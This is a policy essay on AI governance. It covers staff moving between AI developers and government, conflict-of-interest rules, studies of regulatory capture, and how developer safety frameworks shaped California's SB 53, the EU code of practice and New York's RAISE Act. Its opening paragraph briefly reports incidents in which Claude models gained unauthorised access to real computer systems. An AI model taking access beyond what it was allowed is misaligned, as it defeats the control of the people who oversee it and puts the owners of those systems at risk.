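The AI Security Institute said it intended to have METR review its July incident. Anthropic had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it also planned to ask METR for an independent review. METR could therefore investigate both a government evaluator and Anthropic, which gives it access, over incidents involving Anthropic's models. The choice is understandable because few organisations have the skills for this work, but a mistake in METR's methods could affect both reviews.

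Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding that doesn't come from AI companies. This would give governments more people to ask and make it less likely that every assessor had learned the same methods. The institutes would still need developers' permission to test unreleased models, unless a law required developers to give them access.

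## Staff who move between AI companies and government

Many of the frontier model experts a government might want to hire work for developers, and developers also hire people who know how government works. Critics tend to call all of these moves the revolving door. There are four kinds, which differ in who pays the person and which rules apply.

| Move | Who pays | Who directs the work | Usual conflict rules |
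|---|---|---|---|
| A company or think tank seconds staff to government | The employer, often with government reimbursement | The host department | Declaring interests and staying out of some decisions |
| Government posts an official to a company | The government, if the official is there to inspect | The government, for an inspector | No published example at a frontier developer |
| Government hires an evaluator from a developer | The government | The government | Selling shares, recusal and confidentiality |
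| An official leaves to join a developer | The developer | The developer | Limits on lobbying and on using inside information |

### Borrowed staff in Britain

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) advertised a fellowship for 2026–27 that placed outside experts in its policy teams part-time for a year. Fellows stay on their employer's payroll, and DSIT reimburses the employer up to the level of civil service pay. The fellow and the host team design the placement together. The posts included a "Frontier AI Fellow" and an adviser on AI and copyright, where AI companies have a lot of money at stake. DSIT told employers that they would get back someone who understood "how to feed into policy work effectively", which may be a fair return for lending a member of staff but is also a skill that companies pay lobbyists for.

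The best-documented secondments came from outside the AI companies. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, published in March 2026, identified people whom three organisations had placed in DSIT. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, paid for its policy adviser Tom Westgarth to spend 11 months there from November 2024. Westgarth wrote on LinkedIn that he had advised the government on delivering its main AI strategy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The institute replied that he had announced the secondment at the time.

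Laura Gilbert ran the government's in-house AI team until January 2025, then returned to the department for four months to help hand the team over. She was on secondment from the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation in Oxford, and afterwards became head of AI at the Tony Blair Institute. openDemocracy called the arrangement a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. Accounts differ on who employed her during the secondment. openDemocracy's opening paragraphs say the Blair institute hired her and sent her back, while Gilbert named the Ellison Institute. OpenUK's page *Dr Laura Gilbert* lists her as employed by the Ellison Institute, with one day a week at the department and another at the Blair institute.

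The third organisation was Faculty, a British company that sells AI software and advice. It sent a mid-level employee to DSIT for four months from October 2024, and the government declined to tell openDemocracy what the person did there. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, from other departments. Nobody has shown a link between these contracts and the secondment. A government spokesperson made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise and said that the usual ethics rules applied to every secondee.

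None of these organisations is a frontier developer. There appear to be no publicly documented secondments from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind into the British government. Companies can also pay for government expertise without lending staff. Meta gave $1 million for a group of government "AI fellows", but *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services* (Dunton, 2026) lists fellows from universities and the Alan Turing Institute, and none from Meta.

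The true number of secondments from developers could be higher, because the records are poor. The Cabinet Office collects the names of organisations that lend staff to government but won't publish them. The minister said the numbers are so small that the data could identify individuals (Turley, *Cabinet Office*, 2026). DSIT names its fellows only with their permission. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, was asked how many people technology and AI companies had seconded to it, and replied that it did not hold the information (ICO, *IC-384708-Z6P6*, 2025).

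Having few secondees need not prevent disclosure. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) had only three when it received a similar request, and its *FOI reference* lists all three employers, including the Ellison Institute, with start and end dates. It shows that the Ellison secondee is due to stay for two years, but not whether that person is one of the two who were off the ONS payroll.

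### Borrowed staff in the United States

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets American agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, which often keep paying them. It excludes for-profit companies, so a frontier developer can't use it to place an employee in government. The best-known AI dispute over the Act concerns an indirect connection to a developer.

In 2021 Jason Matheny, then a senior adviser in the Biden White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Nearly all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.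 Buchanan later helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep those restrictions.

Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that such fellows were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The documents show who paid whom, but not that a donor influenced the policy. Anthropic's support for the restrictions came later, and a donor may fund people who already agree with him. The case is more useful for showing what conflict rules leave out. Officials have to avoid decisions that affect their own money, but the alleged interest here belonged to a donor to the official's employer.

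A newer programme, the US Tech Force, does recruit from frontier developers. OPM, the government's personnel office, named OpenAI, Google's public-sector business and xAI among the first partners. Partner companies can nominate employees, who take leave, work for the government for two years and then return. Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025) put their government salary at $135,000 to $195,000. According to Nextgov's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), the Justice Department agreed in March 2026 that recruits could also keep unvested company stock, which they would normally lose by leaving.

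That stock could easily matter more to a recruit than the salary. A recruit with $1 million of it would lose $200,000 if the share price fell by a fifth, which is more than the programme's highest annual pay. Federal law already bars officials from decisions that directly affect their own finances, and OPM's director, Scott Kupor, promised further limits on the posts recruits could hold, according to Fortune (2026). Most recruits are supposed to modernise government computer systems, where the conflict is mainly about who gets contracts. The conflict would be much more serious if an agency assigned a recruit to evaluate a former employer's model.

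### Officials inside companies

A government could also send its own staff to a developer, much as the OCC keeps teams of examiners inside large banks. Turley confirmed that the British civil service seconds some staff to outside organisations, but she did not name the organisations. Published records do not name any official whom either government has posted to a frontier developer.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported an arrangement that looks similar, in which Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. The experiment in Gujarat supports that view, since auditors there wrote what suited whoever controlled their income.

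A posted official would be free of that pressure and would hear more than a visiting tester. But the official would also spend every day among the developer's staff, and Kwak expected cultural capture under those conditions. If a government tried this, it would make sense for it to keep full control over the official's promotion and next job, and to have a colleague who stayed at the office review the official's conclusions.

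### The case for hiring from developers

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examined where the US government would find experts in an emergency, such as the theft of a frontier model or an AI agent spreading across networks. It concluded from interviews in government, industry, universities and nonprofits that most such experts work outside government. CAISI and the national laboratories have small, overstretched teams, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of safety and security researchers.

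The US government would struggle to bring in AI experts quickly. Even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months, and a top-level security clearance can take more than a year. Many of the experts can't get a clearance because they aren't American citizens. Others own shares they would have to sell, or worry that a few weeks in government would limit the work they could do for years afterwards. LawAI proposed a reserve corps of experts whom the government has already vetted and trained, and suggested that Congress consider opening the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies, with safeguards against undue influence.

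This is a strong argument for borrowing developers' staff in a crisis, when a government mostly needs people who can say what a model is doing and how to stop it. It gives less support to letting them decide how much risk is acceptable before a release, because that decision takes no special knowledge of the company's systems. LawAI also found essential expertise in universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, so a government doesn't have to take everyone from the companies.

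AISI has also hired permanent staff from developers. Markson reports in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI, left in 2023 to become AISI's chief technology officer, and later became the prime minister's adviser on AI. A prime minister benefits from an adviser who has worked at both a developer and an evaluator. But if the adviser and AISI agree about a model, the prime minister should not treat their views as fully independent.

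The conflict-of-interest rules for such posts can be strict. Ian Hogarth, an investor who became the first chair of the body that is now AISI, owned stakes in Anthropic and several other AI companies. Under the terms in DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), he sold his Anthropic shares at their value on the date of his appointment in June 2023, so he could not profit from any later rise. He also agreed not to share confidential information with outside interests and to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had a stake in. He kept his job at an investment firm but stepped back from its decisions about companies within AISI's remit. Britain removed a financial interest that the American Tech Force lets its recruits keep, although Hogarth's post had far more influence over AI testing than most Tech Force jobs will have.

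### Leaving for a developer

Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025. ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, found no sign that the post was a reward for anything he had done in office. Its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) barred him from lobbying the British government for Anthropic, starting any contact with it on the company's behalf, or advising on bids for government work. He could advise on strategy, economics and geopolitics where this did not conflict with his time as prime minister. He told the committee that he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife.

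Those restrictions ran for two years from the day he left office. Fourteen months had already passed, so they covered only about ten months of his work for Anthropic. The duty not to use privileged information has no end date, but anyone outside the company would find it very hard to know if he broke it.

Matt Clifford's case was more difficult because he planned to join Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. He had also written the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he intended to join the company, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026). In August they agreed that he could remain chair if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help it.

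The news that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, was taking a job at Anthropic became public on 2 September. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, he was to manage the company's relations with governments outside North America, and ARIA was already an Anthropic customer. Both organisations said he had been kept away from their dealings, and nobody has accused him of acting improperly. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, nonetheless called it a clear conflict of interest. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, but the minister asked him to stay until 6 November while the search for a successor began.

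The terms became tighter for those two months. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how the safeguards were working. Clifford also had to withdraw from discussions that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefited Anthropic. Such discussions could make up much of the work of chairing an agency with so much AI research.

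Onwurah's letter had asked whether any conflict would be too large to manage through recusal, and McDonald's reply gave no example of one. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked in its *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) what criteria officials had used and asked for their assessment to be published. McDonald's letter lists the safeguards and names the code of conduct that officials followed, but omits the assessment. He promised a review of how his department handles such conflicts. In this case, publicity and two parliamentary committees did more than the formal process, which had approved the arrangement.

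### Do regulators go easy on future employers?

Sheila Bair, who ran the FDIC during the 2008 financial crisis, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they have regulated, according to PBS. The fear is that officials who want a job at a bank will regulate it leniently. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) contrasts this account with another, called regulatory schooling, in which banks hire former regulators because they understand complicated rules. An official who wants to move then has reason to become an expert, and may even favour strict enforcement because it makes that expertise more valuable.

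If officials were trading leniency for jobs, more of them should leave for banks when enforcement is weak. Using CVs, Lucca and colleagues found that more left when enforcement was intense, and that even more people joined the regulators at those times. They concluded that the schooling explanation fit this pattern better. The pattern is also consistent with the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that examiners were stricter in states where more of them moved into finance, though Lucca worked on both studies.

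This evidence compares states and periods, and does not follow individual officials to see how they treated the bank that later hired them. It could therefore miss a regulator who was strict in general but made an exception for one likely employer. Banks under heavy enforcement might also want former regulators for their contacts, not just their knowledge.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found the opposite when they studied individual American patent examiners, who often go on to work for law firms that file patents. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and to other firms they might have hoped to join. These extra patents tended to be of lower quality. The difference may arise because a patent examiner makes many separate decisions that a firm can trace to one person, while a team usually produces a bank's rating.

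AI evaluators could face both incentives. They can build a reputation by finding jailbreaks, and developers want to hire people who are good at it, so ambition should make evaluators more thorough. But developers don't have the same reason to hire someone known for arguing that their releases should be delayed or that their thresholds for danger are too high. The prospect of a job could improve the tests while discouraging conclusions that developers don't welcome. If governments published enough evaluation reports, researchers could look for this effect by comparing those written by evaluators who later joined a developer with those written by colleagues who stayed in government.

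Lucca and colleagues warned that limiting such moves could make it even harder for regulators to attract good people. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who started in bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, but only 64% of those who started in 2008. The best educated left soonest. A similar objection came up after Detroit's banks collapsed in 1933, when a senator proposed to bar federal examiners from bank jobs for two years. An examiner testified that this would ruin morale because the service offered nothing else to look forward to, and the senator dropped the idea.

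### What conflict rules leave out

Cooling-off periods, recusal and disclosure deal with different problems. A cooling-off period gives inside knowledge time to go out of date, which probably happens quickly in AI, but friendships and contacts last longer. A short ban on lobbying for a new employer, with pay during the gap if necessary, would drive away far fewer skilled people than a lifetime ban on working in the industry. The short ban should start when the new job does, because one that starts when someone leaves office can be mostly over before the job begins.

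Recusal works well for decisions about a single company, such as a contract or a test of its model, but badly for general policy. A rule on what counts as a dangerous model, for example, affects every developer, including one in which an official holds shares. If the official must stay out of work on such rules, the government may have gained little by hiring them.

Disclosure is the easiest of the three and helps outsiders check the other two. The Foreign Office asks its seconded researchers about more than their personal finances. Its *SRF Guidance handling COI fellows* (2026) requires them to declare grants and contracts that their employer has or is bidding for with the department, even if they aren't involved. A similar public register for AI secondees, listing their employers and the policies they worked on, would have answered most of the questions journalists had to ask about DSIT.

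These rules all address what a person stands to gain. Someone can sell every share, turn down every job offer and still think about risk the way colleagues at a developer taught them to, for instance by treating the company's danger thresholds as the default starting point. They have nothing to declare, because they hold the view sincerely and it may well be correct. They also can't recuse themselves from their own assumptions as they can from a decision about a contract. Former employees don't all think alike, though, and some leave a developer because they have come to distrust its judgement.

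An evaluator can limit developers' influence on its view of risk by dividing the work within its teams. Former developer staff could design and run the tests, while people trained elsewhere, perhaps in aviation safety or public health, decide what the results mean for the public. The second group would need enough technical help to avoid deferring to the first. The evaluator could also count how many of the people who sign off a report on a company's model used to work for that company.

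## Whose account of the dangers enters policy

Officials who have absorbed a developer's assumptions may write them into policy. Researchers have looked for evidence of this by interviewing people close to policymaking and by coding news reports. Another method is to compare developers' safety documents with later laws. These methods can show that a government and a developer hold similar views, but showing that the government got its view from the developer is much harder.

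### Seventeen interviews

Wei, Ezell and colleagues carried out 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. Two interviewees were current or former congressional staffers. The others came from universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone working at a company that develops general-purpose models.

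They counted a policy as captured only if it went against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Mechanism | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
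| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Officials giving extra weight to admired experts and executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties to journalists | 7 |

Some interviewees thought companies set the agenda by publishing voluntary safety commitments, which then became the starting point for regulation. A former congressional staffer said companies liked to argue over technical details, which they knew far more about than officials. An AI ethics researcher complained that developers drew attention to the text and images their models produced and treated police, military and surveillance uses as other people's responsibility.

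These are mostly accounts of attempts to influence policy. Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that they had. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would have struggled to agree on which policies were against the public interest.

None of the interviewees suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak thought bank regulators had with the banks. This is only weak evidence against cultural capture, because no interviewee worked for a regulator or a government evaluator, and there were hardly any AI rules to enforce in early 2024.

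### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They had shared 25 among themselves while following the subject. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

The researchers listed 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from lobbying and political donations to ignoring existing laws and hyping technology. Two people coded each article separately and then discussed their differences. They recorded 249 instances of capture, and only 11 articles contained none.

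The articles were hard to code consistently. Before discussing their choices, the two coders had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. They settled on final labels, but a different pair might have settled on others. The results also depended heavily on which articles were included. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected themselves and in 3% of the Reuters articles.

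Some of the labels can't establish capture either. One, "government adopting industry framing", covers officials who repeat or consider only the positions that industry favours. A news article will rarely show whether the officials got those positions from a company, an economist or their own party. Birhane and colleagues accept that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they think policymakers should treat it as an emergency.

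Birhane and colleagues found that the most common arguments used to justify capture were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is unnecessary red tape (15), followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees similarly worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Neither study suggests that companies mainly influence governments by frightening them about catastrophe. However, Birhane and colleagues were looking for arguments against regulation, so their coders might not have recorded a company's warning about its own technology.

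### From company frameworks to law

In a frontier safety framework, a developer names the dangers it tests for and the thresholds at which it will act. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023, drawing on an idea from METR, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Two years later, California's SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for large developers.

California's legislators acknowledged that the idea came from developers. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they found that the major developers had already made these frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. The EU had taken a similar approach two months earlier in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. The code covers the most advanced models in the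 European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| | OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | EU code (July 2025) | California's SB 53 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, loss of control, and harmful manipulation | The same four kinds of weapon, cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading control |
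| Scale of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Who sets the thresholds | OpenAI | The developer, which must justify them | The developer, which must describe them |
| Effect of reaching one | OpenAI requires stronger safeguards | The developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable | The developer must follow its own framework |

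The governments copied the basic arrangement, in which a developer defines levels of dangerous ability and attaches safeguards to them. California also lets a developer meet its reporting duties by publishing a system card, as the leading companies already did. But copying a voluntary practice into law can make it stricter. A large developer in California must now follow its own framework and may not make materially misleading statements about whether it does.

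The list of dangers in the EU code differs in part from the developers' own lists. OpenAI removed persuasion from the main categories in its framework in April 2025. Three months later, the code made harmful manipulation one of four dangers that every signatory must assess. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its own framework that September. It may have been following the regulator, though the dates don't prove that the code prompted the change.

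The code also covers many present harms. When developers list possible risks, they must consider discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes and the concentration of power, among others. But they decide which of these are serious enough to count as systemic risks, whereas they must always count the four named dangers. Birhane and colleagues cite criticism that the drafters weakened the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional.

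California set a much lower bar than OpenAI for what counts as a catastrophe. It also limited how far developers can argue that a model adds little to existing risk. The law disregards the risk from information only if similar information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained model such as those behind chatbots). A company therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model would have given it too. Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it defended Fable 5.

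California's definition is narrower than the EU's on hacking. It includes a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, but apparently not help a model gives a human hacker. The EU code explicitly includes making attacks easier for malicious people.

Neither the EU nor California decided how much dangerous ability is too much. Under the EU code, a developer's risk levels must be measurable, be based mainly on what the model can do, and include at least one level the model hasn't reached. The developer must add a safety margin and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Kwon and Casper point out that this allows developers to treat internal use as less risky and apply weaker safeguards to it. In California, a developer can change its thresholds if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

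Governments had a real say in which harms count, but left the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. The European Commission could reject a developer's reasoning, but to do so its staff would need their own view of where the technology was going. When the code came out, its chairs complained that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the Commission's AI Office, and asked for a dedicated unit to do it.

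The code also lets a developer treat a model that was on the market before the code's publication as a "safe reference model", provided the developer knows enough about the model and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If a new model is no more capable or dangerous than the reference model in the relevant respects, the developer can skip some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access to the new model. This avoids pointless repetition, but a model can become the standard for safety because a company released it early enough, without any government having judged it safe.

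### The rewriting of New York's law

New York shows more clearly how industry pressure can change a law, because the legislature passed one version of the RAISE Act and the governor then demanded another. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that her draft crossed out the original text and replaced it with a near copy of SB 53. City & State (2025) said the changes were made at the behest of wealthy AI developers. Andrews' *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that pressure from the technology industry had conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

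The governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she couldn't replace it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes a compromise that included much of the Californian text but kept several of the legislature's provisions. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect in January 2027.

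New York's original RAISE Act bill would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. The rewrite removed that ban, and California's SB 53 doesn't have one either. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes New York's final law as narrower and less punitive than the earlier version. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment also reduced the number of companies with the fullest duties by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

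Both versions of the law were mainly about catastrophes. Industry pressure seems to have affected how strict it was much more than which dangers it addressed. This is the clearest sign of industry influence in any of these texts, but it doesn't show that the governor had adopted the developers' view of risk. She might have worried about losing investment, or wanted companies to face the same rules in both states.

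The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats one of California's formal findings almost word for word, so the similarity between the two states' laws also shouldn't count as independent agreement. If California made a mistake in defining the dangers, New York probably copied it.

California's law followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. In both states, legislators wanted to go further than their governor would accept.

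### Two opposed charges

Critics accuse governments of adopting developers' views, but differ on which views. Some think governments have adopted developers' focus on catastrophe and so neglect harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination. Talk of catastrophe may even suit a company, because it makes the product sound powerful and moves attention to dangers that nobody can yet blame on the company. Others think governments have adopted developers' confidence that companies can manage catastrophic risks while they keep building more capable models.

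The first charge applies to SB 53, since its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out discrimination, privacy and lost jobs. But SB 53 is a small part of American AI law, and legislators have addressed present harms in other bills. Most state AI laws and proposals deal with subjects such as bias and discrimination, according to Fisher Phillips. ZwillGen (2025) mentions others on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), California passed more than a dozen AI laws in the same year as SB 53.

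The charge is harder to dismiss in a narrower form, which is that rules on everyday harms may fall mainly on the businesses that use a model, such as an employer that screens job applicants with it, rather than on its developer. An expert at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that industry might try to shift requirements from developers to the companies deploying their models. Those companies would then be responsible for the harms that already occur, leaving developers to answer mainly for disasters that have not happened.

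All these texts assume that thresholds and safeguards can make further development acceptable, which supports the second charge. The EU code does require a developer to hold back or withdraw a model if the risk is unacceptable, but the developer is the first to judge whether it is. In California, enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). If officials rarely check a company's framework, publishing one could become a form of riskwashing.

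Governments could have other reasons to write laws like this. A state legislature can't stop companies from building models elsewhere, so requiring more disclosure may be the best it can do. Legislators may also have weighed the benefits of AI against its dangers and sincerely decided that development should continue, as many voters might.

Both charges could be true, because a government might take its list of dangers from developers and also accept their judgement of how much danger is tolerable. But the same event often supports one charge and weakens the other.

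| Evidence | Governments neglect present harms | Governments are too confident about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister Burnham warned that AI might soon develop itself | Supports | Counts against |
| The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | Slightly supports | Counts against |
| New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models | Counts against | Supports |
| The EU code covers manipulation and lists many present harms | Counts against | Little bearing |
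| AISI stopped working on bias | Supports | Little bearing |

New York's decision counts against the first charge because a government preoccupied with catastrophe would have had good reason to keep the ban. Someone who shared the companies' supposed confidence would not have sounded as worried as Burnham did, which counts against the second. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic also sounds worried, so developers may be less uniformly confident than that charge assumes.

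If critics blame developers' influence for both strict action on catastrophe and weak action, no evidence could prove them wrong, so they need to say beforehand what they would expect to see. If that influence leads to strict action on catastrophe, staff and money for work on present harms should shrink as work on catastrophe grows. If it leads to weak action, governments should rarely set limits stricter than the developers' own. So far, governments have mostly set no limits, which fits the claim about weak action better.

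Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* makes a third accusation, that rules written for a particular technology end up protecting its largest companies from competition. The evidence for this one is weaker. SB 53 imposes its fullest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so small rivals avoid them. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them, an economist, thought that legal barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. A large company may still benefit from a law that makes its rivals do what it already does. A former congressional staffer suggested that this could lead such companies to support regulation.

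### Where else the views could have come from

The fear of losing control of AI is older than the companies that now write about it. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good discussed machines that could design better machines, and saw that people would need a way to keep them under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the same danger, *Superintelligence*, came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. A minister who worries about loss of control may therefore hold a view that developers share but did not invent.

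Even an old idea may have reached the minister through industry, though. Scientists can publish a warning for decades without much effect until a wealthy company repeats it. Companies can also choose which scientists get a hearing. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them, without paying anyone to change their mind. Such experts may be honest and still owe much of their influence to the industry.

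Ties to a company also do not show that someone shares its outlook. One interviewee recalled asking a group of researchers at an AI ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence, whether they had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and learning that a large share had.

In California, campaigners' account of the dangers had the most direct influence on the law. The state legislature's analysis of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The law also cites a working group on frontier AI whose report the governor had commissioned. The campaigners may have taken the idea of a safety framework from developers, but they wanted to turn the companies' promises into duties. Developers might therefore have influenced the law's form without choosing its purpose.

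Elected governments also change their view of risk for their own reasons. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that the British institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech and would set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had always been on security. But Rishi Sunak's government had also asked the institute to study social harms, and the institute had invited applications for grants to research them.

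Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, saw the change as a sign that the government no longer considered bias a priority. He warned that it could leave no one to deal with a whole range of harms. Meyer asked the government who would monitor AI bias instead and had received no answer by the time of publication.

On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. Politics explains the timing at least as well as a link between the two announcements does. Earlier that week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which referred to inclusive AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. A British government that wanted good relations with Washington and investment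 from AI companies had reason to drop the work on bias and sign the agreement, even if Anthropic had never asked it to change the institute's task.

In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained about censorship and regulation when he announced the new name. His complaint resembled the industry's argument that rules hold back innovation, but the president's party had long held that position too, so the resemblance is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

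The British institute continued to study whether AI could escape human control, although Meyer thought it seemed to have stopped doing that too. In 2026 it tested whether models stayed within their instructions, and it warned Burnham that AI capabilities might outpace human oversight. The institute therefore kept the dangers that appear in developers' frameworks and dropped one that is mostly absent from them. The events of that week suggest that ministers and their relations with Washington influenced its priorities more than developers did, although the documents alone might give the opposite impression.
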